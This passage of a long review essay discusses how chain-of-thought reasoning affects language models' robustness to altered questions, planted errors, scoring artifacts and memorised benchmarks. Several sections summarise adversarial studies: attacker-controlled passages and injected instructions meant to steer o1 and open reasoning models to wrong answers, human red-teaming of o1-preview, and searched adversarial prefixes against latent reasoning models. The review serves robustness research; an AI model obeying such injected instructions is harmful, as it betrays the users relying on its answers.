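With unlimited steps, the bound becomes *C*‖*δ*‖/(1 − *γ*). If the answer stays right when the final state changes by up to *R*, the theory guarantees the right answer only for perturbations no larger than *R*(1 − *γ*)/*C*. Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps reduce a perturbation's effect, but that even infinitely many can't remove it.

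Neither conclusion follows from the formula. The bound falls with more steps only if *A* is larger than *C*/(1 − *γ*). But the first state is *f*(0, *x*), so the Lipschitz assumption means *A* is at most *C*, which is never larger than *C*/(1 − *γ*). The bound therefore rises with more steps, or stays level if *γ* is zero. If *A* and *C* are both 1 and *γ* is 0.5, the multiplier of ‖*δ*‖ is 1.5 after one step and 1.75 after two, and it approaches 2 as more steps are added.

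The actual change may be far below the upper bound, so a rising bound doesn't mean that reasoning does harm, and a bound above zero doesn't prove that any effect remains after unlimited steps. The assumption also doesn't fit text well, because a model chooses one word at a time, and a tiny change in its probabilities can replace "subtract" with "add".

### Steadier answers under different prompts

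The experiments in the same paper are better evidence of a benefit than the formula is, but they measure prompt sensitivity rather than a robustness gap. Wang and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied the prompt, using between 11 and 29 wordings for each model and test. They then calculated the "output fluctuation", which is the entropy of the answers (a standard measure of spread) divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if every prompt leads to the same answer, even a wrong one, and 1 if every prompt leads to a different answer.

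The tests were MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each cell shows average accuracy, then fluctuation:

| Model | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2%, 0.475 | 11.2%, 0.622 | 17.5%, 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8%, 0.366 | 41.0%, 0.350 | 26.6%, 0.467 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 64.8%, 0.158 | 44.8%, 0.292 | 28.5%, 0.371 |
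| Qwen3-8B | 77.2%, 0.097 | 46.9%, 0.162 | 37.3%, 0.214 |

The two versions of Llama 3.1 give the fairest comparison. On MATH, the version trained to reason was more consistent and much more accurate. On GPQA, it was also more consistent but only 2 points more accurate, so most of the added consistency came from agreement on wrong answers or from questions it already tended to get right.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to reason in exactly *K* steps, for *K* from 1 to 16. Fluctuation fell as *K* increased, then levelled off. They take the plateau as support for their theory, but it would also appear if some questions were too hard and the models were guessing.

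The paper's estimates of *γ* also cast doubt on its formula. All 12 are below 1, as the theory requires, but for Llama 3.1 8B the estimate is 0.476 on MATH and 0.014 on GPQA. At 0.014, the terms that depend on *K* are almost zero by the second step, so the formula can't explain any benefit from later steps.

### Putting errors into the chain

Other researchers have tested how errors spread by planting them. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models a GSM8K problem with the opening lines of its solution and asked them to finish it. Each model saw a correct opening and a corrupted one. The corruptions were of five kinds, with 100 problems for each:

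- An arithmetic error, such as "9 × 4 = 15".
- A change of units, such as 14,400 seconds in place of 240 minutes.
- A false authority, which adds that the problem's author believes some wrong equation.
- Skipped steps, after which the model has to give its answer.
- Extra steps, which pad a correct solution with irrelevant remarks.

The table shows the drop in accuracy from the correct opening to the corrupted one, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

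| Model | Arithmetic error | Changed units | False authority | Skipped steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 11 | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 20 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of all 13 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

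Arithmetic errors reduced accuracy the most, mainly in small models. In one problem, the opening gave 42 + 14 as 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 without comment. In another, the opening gave 40 − 7 as 89, and Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and continued with 33. For each tenfold increase in size, models kept about 19 percentage points more of their original accuracy after an arithmetic error. The figure was 6.5 points for changed units and about 3 or less for the other corruptions. These figures are rough because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the commercial models.

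The results for units and extra steps are harder to interpret. Some questions don't specify a unit for the answer, as the paper acknowledges, so a reasonable answer of 14,400 seconds may have been marked wrong. In the paper's example of extra steps, the padded text already contains the final answer, so a model that copies it will look robust to irrelevant remarks.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted reasoning chains that the models had written. They took questions that a model had solved in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the new answer was wrong, they counted the error as having spread.

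With Gemma-2-9B, errors spread in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The original experiment used changed numbers and operators only on GSM8K and false statements only on the other two, so Jia and Mu added the missing combinations:

| Corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
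|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The same type of corruption was 16 times as likely to spread on the harder task. On GSM8K, Gemma usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error, which suggests it could solve these problems without relying on the written step. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it and adding 3.

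The sixteenfold rise is the largest in the paper. With false statements the rise was threefold, and changed numbers spread in only 16% to 19% of cases on two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions. Jia and Mu attribute to difficulty 98.8% of the variation their regression explains. But they define difficulty by which test or task a question came from, so this share includes every other difference between the tests. The range within MMLU is cleaner evidence because all its questions have the same format. Errors spread in 7.5% of cases in its high-school psychology questions and 53.7% in its "global facts" questions.

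Faulty scoring also inflated the average for BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, human annotators found that errors had spread in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. Multistep arithmetic was probably unaffected because its answers are whole numbers, which are easy to check.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 12% of errors spread on GSM8K and about 78% on multistep arithmetic. Far fewer spread in a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with rates of 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. However, the BIG-Bench Hard figure covers only the 20% of questions that the model had originally solved.

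The effect of an error also seems to depend on how the model receives it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, a wrong calculation lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 35 points, nearly three times the 12% in Jia and Mu's experiment. One possible reason is that *Fragile Thoughts* presented the opening as part of a given solution, which a model may be less likely to check. Another is that Jia and Mu kept only problems that Llama had already solved.

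### From a corrupted chain to an altered question

Both experiments plant an error but leave the question intact, so a model can recover by returning to the question. A distracting sentence is part of the question, and the model has to write the bad step itself. Suppose the daughter's 12 books lead to a bad step in 20% of attempts, and the model fails to correct 40% of those. Accuracy then drops by 0.20 × 0.40, or 8 percentage points. Experiments with planted errors estimate only the 40%, which is the share of bad steps that the model fails to correct.

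They may also underestimate it. Checking the arithmetic is enough to catch "40 − 7 = 89", but "50 + 12 = 62" is correct arithmetic that counts the wrong books. A model that misread the question that way may well approve the line on a second look. Longer chains can therefore give the model more places to bring in the 12, which raises the first number, and more chances to take it out, which lowers the second.

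Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, connected the two kinds of test by swapping chains. They searched for short prefixes that misled the small model Qwen3-0.6B, saved its reasoning on the original and altered questions, and then had it answer each question with each chain:

| Question | Chain from the original question | Chain from the altered question |
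|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7% | 35.3% |
| Altered | 70.3% | 32.3% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on the chain of thought. The altered question harmed the model's reasoning but had practically no further effect when the model gave its answer. This doesn't show that a good chain makes a model robust, because a finished chain often contains the answer, and the model could have copied it.

### More time to think

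Experimenters can make a reasoning model reason for longer without rewriting the prompt. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In their main tests, the models had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that an attacker controlled. The attacker aimed for one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

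The attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although OpenAI hadn't trained the models against these attacks. In some cases the rate rose first. For example, when the attacker wanted a model to give seven times the correct answer, the model couldn't work out that number with very little reasoning.

More reasoning didn't reliably help when the rules were ambiguous. In tests of whether the models would assist with misuse, even human judges often disagreed about which replies broke the rules, and attackers kept finding requests that were arguably allowed.

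Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Attacks that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time when replayed at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Replayed attacks can make a defence look better than it is, but the fresh attacks also succeeded less often at the highest level.

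A model can resist an attack and still answer incorrectly. If the correct answer is 50 and an attacker wants the model to say 42, the attack fails when the model says 41, but the answer is still wrong. Zaremba and colleagues came closer to measuring a robustness gap when they had a version of o1 classify images with and without changes designed to mislead it. More reasoning raised accuracy on both kinds of images, but that alone doesn't show that the gap narrowed.

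Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open reasoning models. They set the reasoning length to between 100 and 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A program cut off the reasoning at the limit and prompted the model for its final answer. If the model stopped early, the program added "Wait," to make it continue reasoning.

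QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the stray instructions planted in its input when its reasoning chains were longest, compared with about 35% when they were shortest. Wu and colleagues credit this mainly to their prompt, which told the models not to follow such instructions. Longer reasoning gave the models room to apply the rule. The gain therefore reflects both the targeted prompt and the larger budget, and a run without the rule would show the effect of the budget alone. The budget made little difference on openly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

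The result reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the chain instead of the final reply. One 14B model's chains were free of unwanted content about 90% of the time at 100 tokens and less than 20% at 16,000. Their explanation is that if each token has a probability *p* of being harmful, a chain of *L* tokens has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ chance of containing at least one harmful token. For *p* = 0.0001, that is 1% at 100 tokens and 80% at 16,000.

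This is a concern when a chain of reasoning might reveal a secret, because later steps can't undo the disclosure. It applies less to wrong answers, since mentioning the daughter's 12 books does no harm if a later step rules them out.

The benefit of a larger budget may also depend on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already fairly robust, and that light training on attacked data can increase this benefit.

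The evidence is less favourable for distracting sentences, which contain no instruction to refuse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every question correctly with minimal reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as the reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

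In one of the paper's two designs, the researchers controlled how much the models reasoned. In the other, the models set their own reasoning length, and the researchers compared shorter answers with longer ones. R1's steep fall appeared only in the second design, so its long reasoning may have been a result of confusion rather than the cause. Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both designs, which is better evidence that length itself hurt performance.

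*Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares accuracy on questions with and without distractors, so it can show whether the gap changes with answer length. The researchers sorted five answers to each question by length. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue, which requires facts from several documents, and on TauBench-Retail, a set of customer-service tasks, but less accurate on two other tests. With misleading distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four. The gap on MuSiQue and TauBench-Retail was therefore wider among longer answers. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a model may still write more on the attempts where it gets confused.

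All these budget experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the effects may not hold for current ones.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models reason without writing words. These latent reasoning models carry their intermediate results in a short series of vectors, often about ten, which takes much less computation than a long text. Chen and colleagues compared five of them with ordinary models that write out their steps. For each model, they ran a separate search for a five-token prefix that would lead it to a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for two pairs, each built on the same underlying model:

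| Model | Reasoning | Original | Altered | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Text | 40.7% | 25.3% | 15.3 points | 38% |
| CODI | Hidden | 56.0% | 3.9% | 52.1 points | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Text | 77.3% | 61.4% | 15.9 points | 21% |
| CoLaR | Hidden | 27.3% | 0.2% | 27.1 points | 99% |

The hidden-state models lost far more on either scale. Stray numbers seem to be a particular weakness. About 70% of the prefixes that most reduced CODI's accuracy contained numbers, compared with 1% for Llama. When Chen and colleagues excluded numbers from the prefix search, CODI's accuracy under attack rose from 7.8% to 26.0%.

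They suggest that writing out the reasoning gives a model more opportunity to correct an initial misreading. That is plausible, but CODI and CoLaR also had further training that the models they were compared with didn't, which may have made them fragile. It would be fairer to compare them with models trained on the same problems with written steps.

On altered questions, swapping in the text chain from the original question had restored almost all of Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy. Swapping in the hidden chain raised CODI's accuracy only from 2.7% to 25.7%, less than half of the 56.0% it scored on original questions. In CODI, the altered question evidently also affected the answer directly, without going through the chain.

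### Raising the strength in stages

Most robustness tests use only one strength of perturbation, so they can't show whether a model fails at the slightest change or only at an extreme one. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) alters the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic at five levels. For most kinds of alteration, the level depends on how much of the text actually changed, not on how much change Golsefid requested.

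The first row below shows accuracy on the original problems. The other rows show weighted accuracy on altered versions, with more heavily altered versions counting more.

| Alteration | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
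| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding on the topic | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Golsefid also records each model's "collapse point", the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the originals. With irrelevant sentences, GPT-4o-mini collapsed at level 1, the mildest, while the other three never did. With noise, Phi-4-mini collapsed at level 2. With conflicting instructions, every model collapsed, but GPT-4o-mini did so at level 2 and o4-mini and Gemini only at level 5.

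The reasoning model, o4-mini, did best on all of these, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to reasoning. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini both wrote out full solutions, so visible steps weren't enough to make them robust. A model can also carry out every step correctly and still answer a problem that has no valid answer. On a separate set of problems with impossible premises, o4-mini pointed out the impossibility only 7% or 8% of the time, compared with 47% for the much weaker Phi-4-mini.

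### When reasoning narrows the gap

A smaller drop in accuracy from original to altered questions can be misleading, because reasoning usually raises accuracy on the original questions too. If a larger budget raises accuracy from 90% to 98% on original questions and from 75% to 92% on altered ones, the drop shrinks from 15 points to 6. But the budget removes 80% of the errors on original questions (from 10 per 100 to 2) and only 68% of those on altered ones (from 25 to 8). The drop shrinks largely because accuracy on the original questions could rise by at most 10 points.

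Reasoning is most likely to help specifically with altered inputs when the model has a clear rule to apply, such as an instruction to ignore a marked passage, or when it can check a step against something reliable, as Gemini did with the $89. It is less likely to help when the model has misjudged which facts matter, because every later step can be correct and still lead to the wrong answer, 62. When reasoning can fix few of the errors a perturbation causes, scores on the original and altered inputs may rise together, as they nearly did when Romanou and colleagues added chain-of-thought to Opus 4.5 and narrowed its gap by less than half a point.

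## Failures produced by scoring, faulty items or memorised originals

Some gap remained under nearly every prompt, but a gap may exist even when the alterations never confused the model. Suppose a model can solve 72 of 100 problems, altered or not, and has memorised the answers to 8 originals that it can't solve. It scores 80% on the originals. It solves the same 72 problems in their altered versions, but the answer key is wrong for 7 of them, and the scoring program can't read its correct replies to 5 others. Its recorded score on the altered problems is therefore 60%, a drop of 20 points.

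All three kinds of error occur in real tests, but the share of a measured gap that they explain varies widely between tests.

### Three ways to score one answer

Suppose the library problem is a multiple-choice question with options A (50), B (62), C (90) and D (130), and the model replies, "The shelves still hold fifty books." A team could score this reply in three ways.

Log-likelihood scoring ignores the reply. A program looks at how probable the model finds each option's label as the next piece of text, and records the most probable one as the model's answer:

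$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A, B, C, D\}} \log p(a \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here the model's most likely next word is "The", so all four labels are improbable. If B has a probability of 0.3% and A has 0.2%, the program records B and marks the model wrong.

Pattern matching searches the reply for a fixed form, such as "The answer is" followed by a letter. The reply contains no such phrase, so the program again marks it wrong.

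The third way is to give another language model the question, the correct answer and the reply, and have it judge whether the reply matches the answer. It would match "fifty books" to option A and mark the reply correct.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the scoring method matters. They gave seven models six sets of questions, each under 12 prompt templates paraphrased by GPT-4o. The templates differed in whether they lettered or numbered the options and in the form of answer they requested. The researchers scored the replies by the usual rules and then again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

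The largest difference was for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. A standard deviation that large within a 65-point range means that the scores bunched near both ends. The scoring seems to have worked under some templates and done no better than guessing under others. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't lie more than about 2.5 points apart, so this is probably a slip for 1.7.)

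Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under different templates. The first two columns of figures below show the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. The last column shows how often one model's 12 replies to a question were all right or all wrong, as graded by people on 50 questions from each set.

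| Test | Rank agreement, rules | Rank agreement, judge | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | no rules available | 0.81 | 88% |

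The first three rows compare four open models. Agreement with the judge in these rows rises to about 0.9 or more if the three commercial models are included, but it is easy to rank small models against large ones.

MATH is the exception, because its scoring rules were already good. The scoring program simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether two are equivalent, so it accepts a correct answer in several forms. This suggests that the problem comes from crude rules rather than from rule-based scoring in general. Robustness gaps on mathematics problems are therefore less likely to come from scoring than gaps on multiple-choice tests are, if the scoring rules are this careful.

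### What the human check adds

A lenient judge could make results look stable, so Hua and colleagues recruited three students to grade 3,600 replies. The students agreed closely with the judge overall, with a kappa of 0.92 (kappa measures agreement, allowing for chance, and has a maximum of 1). Kappa was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed more among themselves.

The students' grades also show that the models were less steady than the averages suggest, since gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. Across all six sets, the models got 27% of questions right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%. That figure could be off by about 14 points because the set had only 50 questions, and a question counts as changed if just one of its 12 results differs. But scoring can't explain these changes, because people graded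 the replies.

The study varied the prompt template but not the questions, so it did not test typos, distracting sentences or adversarial inputs. It shows that poor scoring can exaggerate prompt sensitivity, but not that poor scoring creates robustness gaps.

Scoring creates a gap only if it misses a larger share of correct answers on the altered questions than on the originals. If it misses 10% of correct answers on both, true accuracies of 80% and 60% are measured as 72% and 54%. The absolute drop shrinks from 20 points to 18, and the relative drop stays at 25%. But if it misses none on the originals and 25% on the altered questions, a model that solves 80% of both will seem to fall from 80% to 60%.

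This can happen when an alteration disturbs the form of the reply. It may explain why padding pushed Llama 3.1 8B below chance in the tests by Romanou and colleagues. Regrading the same replies under every prompt, with a judge model or human graders, would test this by showing how much of the gap remains. The judge model also needs checking on altered questions, since Hua and colleagues checked theirs only on ordinary ones.

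### Questions with the wrong answer

Even a perfect judge will mark a correct reply wrong if the answer key is wrong. For example, if a team adds "A reader returns 12 books" as a distractor but leaves the answer in the key at 50, a model that correctly counts the returned books is marked wrong.

Such faults are common when a language model writes the altered questions. In building GSM-Plus, Li and colleagues had people revise 18.85% of GPT-4's versions. Some "distractors" changed the answer. Other versions contained extra changes, made no sense, were far too hard or came with a wrong answer. The share that people accepted without revision depended heavily on the kind of alteration:

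| Alteration | Accepted as written |
|---|---|
| Rewording | 97.5% |
| More digits | 92.6% |
| Different numbers | 91.5% |
| Added distractor | 88.3% |
| Missing fact | 87.8% |
| Decimals and fractions | 84.2% |
| Added step | 75.8% |
| Reversed problem | 29.8% |

If a team had used these drafts unchecked, and every reply to a faulty question had been marked wrong, a model with 80% accuracy would have lost about 15 points because of the faulty questions alone. That would be a large part of many published gaps.

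Correcting the draft questions widened GPT-4's drop in score from 5.9 to 7.7 points. Li and colleagues report that it scored 93.3% on the originals, 87.4% on its own drafts and 85.6% after people had corrected them. One possible reason is that GPT-4 had also written the draft answers, so it could repeat its own mistakes and be marked correct. Whatever the reason, faulty questions don't explain GPT-4's gap on the finished test.

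Human checking may also have missed some doubtful questions, since checkers agreed about 90% of the time when at least three people checked the same question. But qualified people scored nearly 99% on a sample of the finished questions, so few answer keys are likely to be wrong.

Simple alterations produce fewer faulty items. Romanou and colleagues found that only 0.2% of the judged cases in *Brittlebench* had lost crucial information. If those were all unfair and a model got every one wrong, its average score would fall by 0.2 points, whereas the most harmful word-level noise lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and also served as the judge, so it could have missed its own mistakes, although most models' scores fell little on paraphrases.

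Ambiguous items are harder to check than items with errors. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the two language models that checked the kiwi-style remarks agreed with a kappa of only 0.32, so it is unclear whether many of those remarks count as irrelevant. A careful team would report the robustness gap for both a strict and a lenient selection of items.

Templates avoid some of these problems because a program calculates each new answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave their GSM-Symbolic templates conditions that keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers of toys. They read 10 random questions from each template and, after testing all the models, rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. This last check should find impossible questions, but it would miss an ambiguous one if two models read it as the team intended.

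### When the original score is too high

A gap may appear because the original score is too high. GSM8K's test questions have been public since 2021, and copies may have entered models' training data. A model that has memorised the answer to the library problem will write 50 without working it out, but that answer is wrong if someone changes 6 shelves to 7. The score then falls to the model's real level, and the gap measures how much memorisation inflated the original score.

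Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for this pattern by generating 50 new versions from each of their 100 templates, which produced 50 test sets of 100 questions. Each question required the same reasoning steps as its original. They tested 25 models on these sets, using eight chain-of-thought demonstrations.

Scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was higher than the average on the new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. Gemma2-9b-it scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the new sets, while GPT-4o hardly changed, at 95% and 94.9%.

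The team then changed only the names (people, foods, places and currencies) or only the numbers. With new names, the original score was close to the middle of the distribution. With new numbers, the average fell and the scores spread out more. Changing both hurt performance most.

Memorised answers would produce this pattern. A model that had memorised the answer 50 would still be right if the librarian became a bookseller, but wrong if a seventh shelf were added. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some test questions may have entered the models' training data, but they did not search that data. A simpler possible explanation is that changing the numbers, unlike changing the names, can make the arithmetic harder.

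### The dispute over the statistics

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024), a post on a machine-learning conference's blog, re-analyses these results and disputes how much they show. It applied Fisher's exact test to each model's two scores. The test calculates how likely a difference at least as large would be if the model were equally accurate on both kinds of question. The difference was not significant for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new questions, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better.

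Two of those four results are probably errors in the original table. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average (25.6%) and standard deviation (3.25) on the new questions, although they solved 50% and 33% of the originals, respectively. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have identical results. When *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* repeated the test, Gemma-7b fell only from 48.0% to 47.7%. Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%, whereas the original table shows it rising from 61% to 74.6%.

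The two sides disagree mainly about how to treat the original score. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated it as an exact number and tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from it. For Gemma2-9b-it, the new scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.0/√50, or 0.4. A 7.9-point difference is then about 19 standard errors. But the original score comes from a single set of 100 questions, and the test doesn't account for the sampling error in that score.

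Fisher's test has the opposite problem. It treats the original and new questions as unrelated, although each new question shares a template with an original. Much of the chance variation between two sets of questions comes from differences in difficulty, but here the problems match. ICLR Blogposts acknowledge that the scores varied less than their model predicts, probably for this reason.

One check for these 100 problems is to treat the originals as a 51st set. If they were no easier than the other 50 sets, a model's score on them should fall within the same distribution as its other scores. Gemma2-9b-it's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above its average, which would rarely happen by chance. Phi-3.5-mini's is 1.7 above, which is less unusual, and GPT-4o's is in the middle. Most of the other models' original scores are also well above average, so the originals seem to have been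 easier for many of these models.

The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 25 answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions contain easy numbers, nearly every model will do better on them. ICLR Blogposts also notes that related models tend to behave alike. It therefore analysed two groups of seven models, one with the largest model from each family and one with the smallest, and found only weak evidence of an overall drop (p = 0.047 and p = 0.078).

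In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver who understands a problem should get every renamed version right, so any variation in score is a sign of weak reasoning. They would look only at whether a model that solved the original also solves the renamed version. This is a reasonable standard for an ideal solver, but a model will solve some originals by luck, so it would fail some of the renamed versions even if it found both versions equally hard.

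### Bigger numbers

Better evidence suggests that larger numbers are one reason the new questions were harder. In the example Mirzadeh and colleagues use, the original problem has 62 toys, but the template draws a total between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original question. ICLR Blogposts used separate addition tests to estimate how often a model would do all three calculations in this problem correctly. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original's. That 4.5-point difference is almost as large as the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test, though it comes from one template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

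Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that modern models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. They extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. This gap grows over several steps. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right is 95.7% at the GSM8K rate and 93.4% at the GSM-Symbolic rate. Arithmetic errors could therefore explain roughly 2 points of Gemma's 7.9-point drop.

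*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* examined the whole set and confirmed that its numbers tend to be larger than the originals. With the original prompt, 8 of 20 open models had a significant drop, but only phi-2's remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Four of the eight drops were no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers.

The paper also ran these eight models under four other prompts, which helps to separate memorisation from arithmetic. One reworded the demonstrations, and another divided each solution into "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two were program-of-thought prompts, where an interpreter does the arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on the originals, then on the new versions:

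| Prompt | phi-2 | gemma-2-9b | Mathstral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0%, 39.7% | 69.0%, 61.1% | 82.0%, 75.1% |
| Reworded | 45.0%, 37.0% | 67.0%, 61.5% | 73.0%, 68.7% |
| Structured | 63.0%, 46.0% | 72.0%, 71.2% | 78.0%, 77.7% |
| Simple program | 63.0%, 66.6% | 68.0%, 65.8% | 75.0%, 78.9% |
| Structured program | 66.0%, 63.8% | 68.0%, 67.9% | 78.0%, 79.6% |

Phi-2's 20-point drop disappeared when it used an interpreter. Its accuracy rose slightly on the original problems and by more than 24 points on the new versions. If memorised answers had inflated the original score, the gap should have closed through a fall in accuracy on the originals. Phi-2 could evidently set up the new problems but was getting the arithmetic wrong.

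The paper attributes the drops of gemma-2-9b and Mathstral to patterns learned in training, because the size of the numbers hardly affected the drops. The accuracies support this only in part. With the structured prompt, gemma-2-9b gained 10 points on the new versions and 3 on the originals, so its original score doesn't look inflated. Mathstral lost 4 points on the originals and gained about 3 on the new versions, so memorisation may have helped it somewhat under the familiar prompt. However, each original question is worth a full point, so a change of 3 or 4 points on the originals is only three or four questions and could be chance.

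A model may also have memorised the steps of a solution rather than its answer, and could then solve every version from the template by putting the new numbers into those steps. GSM-Symbolic can't detect this, because the steps are the same in every version. These models are also small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much memorisation helps the current leading models.

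### Why the prompt may make no difference

All of these errors can persist when the prompt changes. A wrong answer key stays wrong under a chain-of-thought prompt, and the model's weights still contain whatever it memorised. Scoring errors are more likely to vary, because prompts affect the form of the reply, but they can persist too. Suppose an alteration changes the correct answer from 3 to 2.5. If the model writes "5/2" under every prompt and the scoring program accepts only decimals, the program will reject the answer every time.

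The gaps can still grow or shrink as the prompt changes. In the made-up results below, a model's true ability depends only on the prompt and is the same on original and altered questions. In one test, the answer key or scoring program wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers to the altered questions. In the other, the model has memorised the answers to 20% of the originals, whether or not it can solve them.

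| True accuracy under the prompt | Drop from rejected answers | Drop from memorised originals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% to 45%, 5 points | 60% to 50%, 10 points |
| 70% | 70% to 63%, 7 points | 76% to 70%, 6 points |
| 90% | 90% to 81%, 9 points | 92% to 90%, 2 points |

When correct answers to the altered questions are wrongly rejected, a better prompt looks less robust because the model gives more correct answers that can be rejected. Memorised originals make a better prompt look more robust, because the model can solve more of them without recalling the answers. If both errors are present, their effects can partly cancel and leave a drop of similar size under every prompt, which a team could easily mistake for a stable weakness in the model.

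Running more prompts won't show whether a failure comes from scoring, a faulty item or a memorised original. People can grade a sample of the replies marked wrong, which will expose both scoring errors and wrong answer keys. To check for memorisation, researchers can write new problems after the model's training has ended, match them to the originals in difficulty, and alter the new problems instead of the originals.

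## Whether the same questions fail each time

A similar drop under every prompt can hide failures on different questions. Suppose a model solves 100 original questions under both prompt A and prompt B, then gets 20 of the altered versions wrong under each. The robustness gap is 20 points both times and the interaction is zero. These made-up results show two ways this could happen:

| Altered questions | Same failures | Unrelated failures |
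|---|---|---|
| Wrong under both prompts | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong under A only | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong under B only | 0 | 16 |
| Right under both prompts | 80 | 64 |

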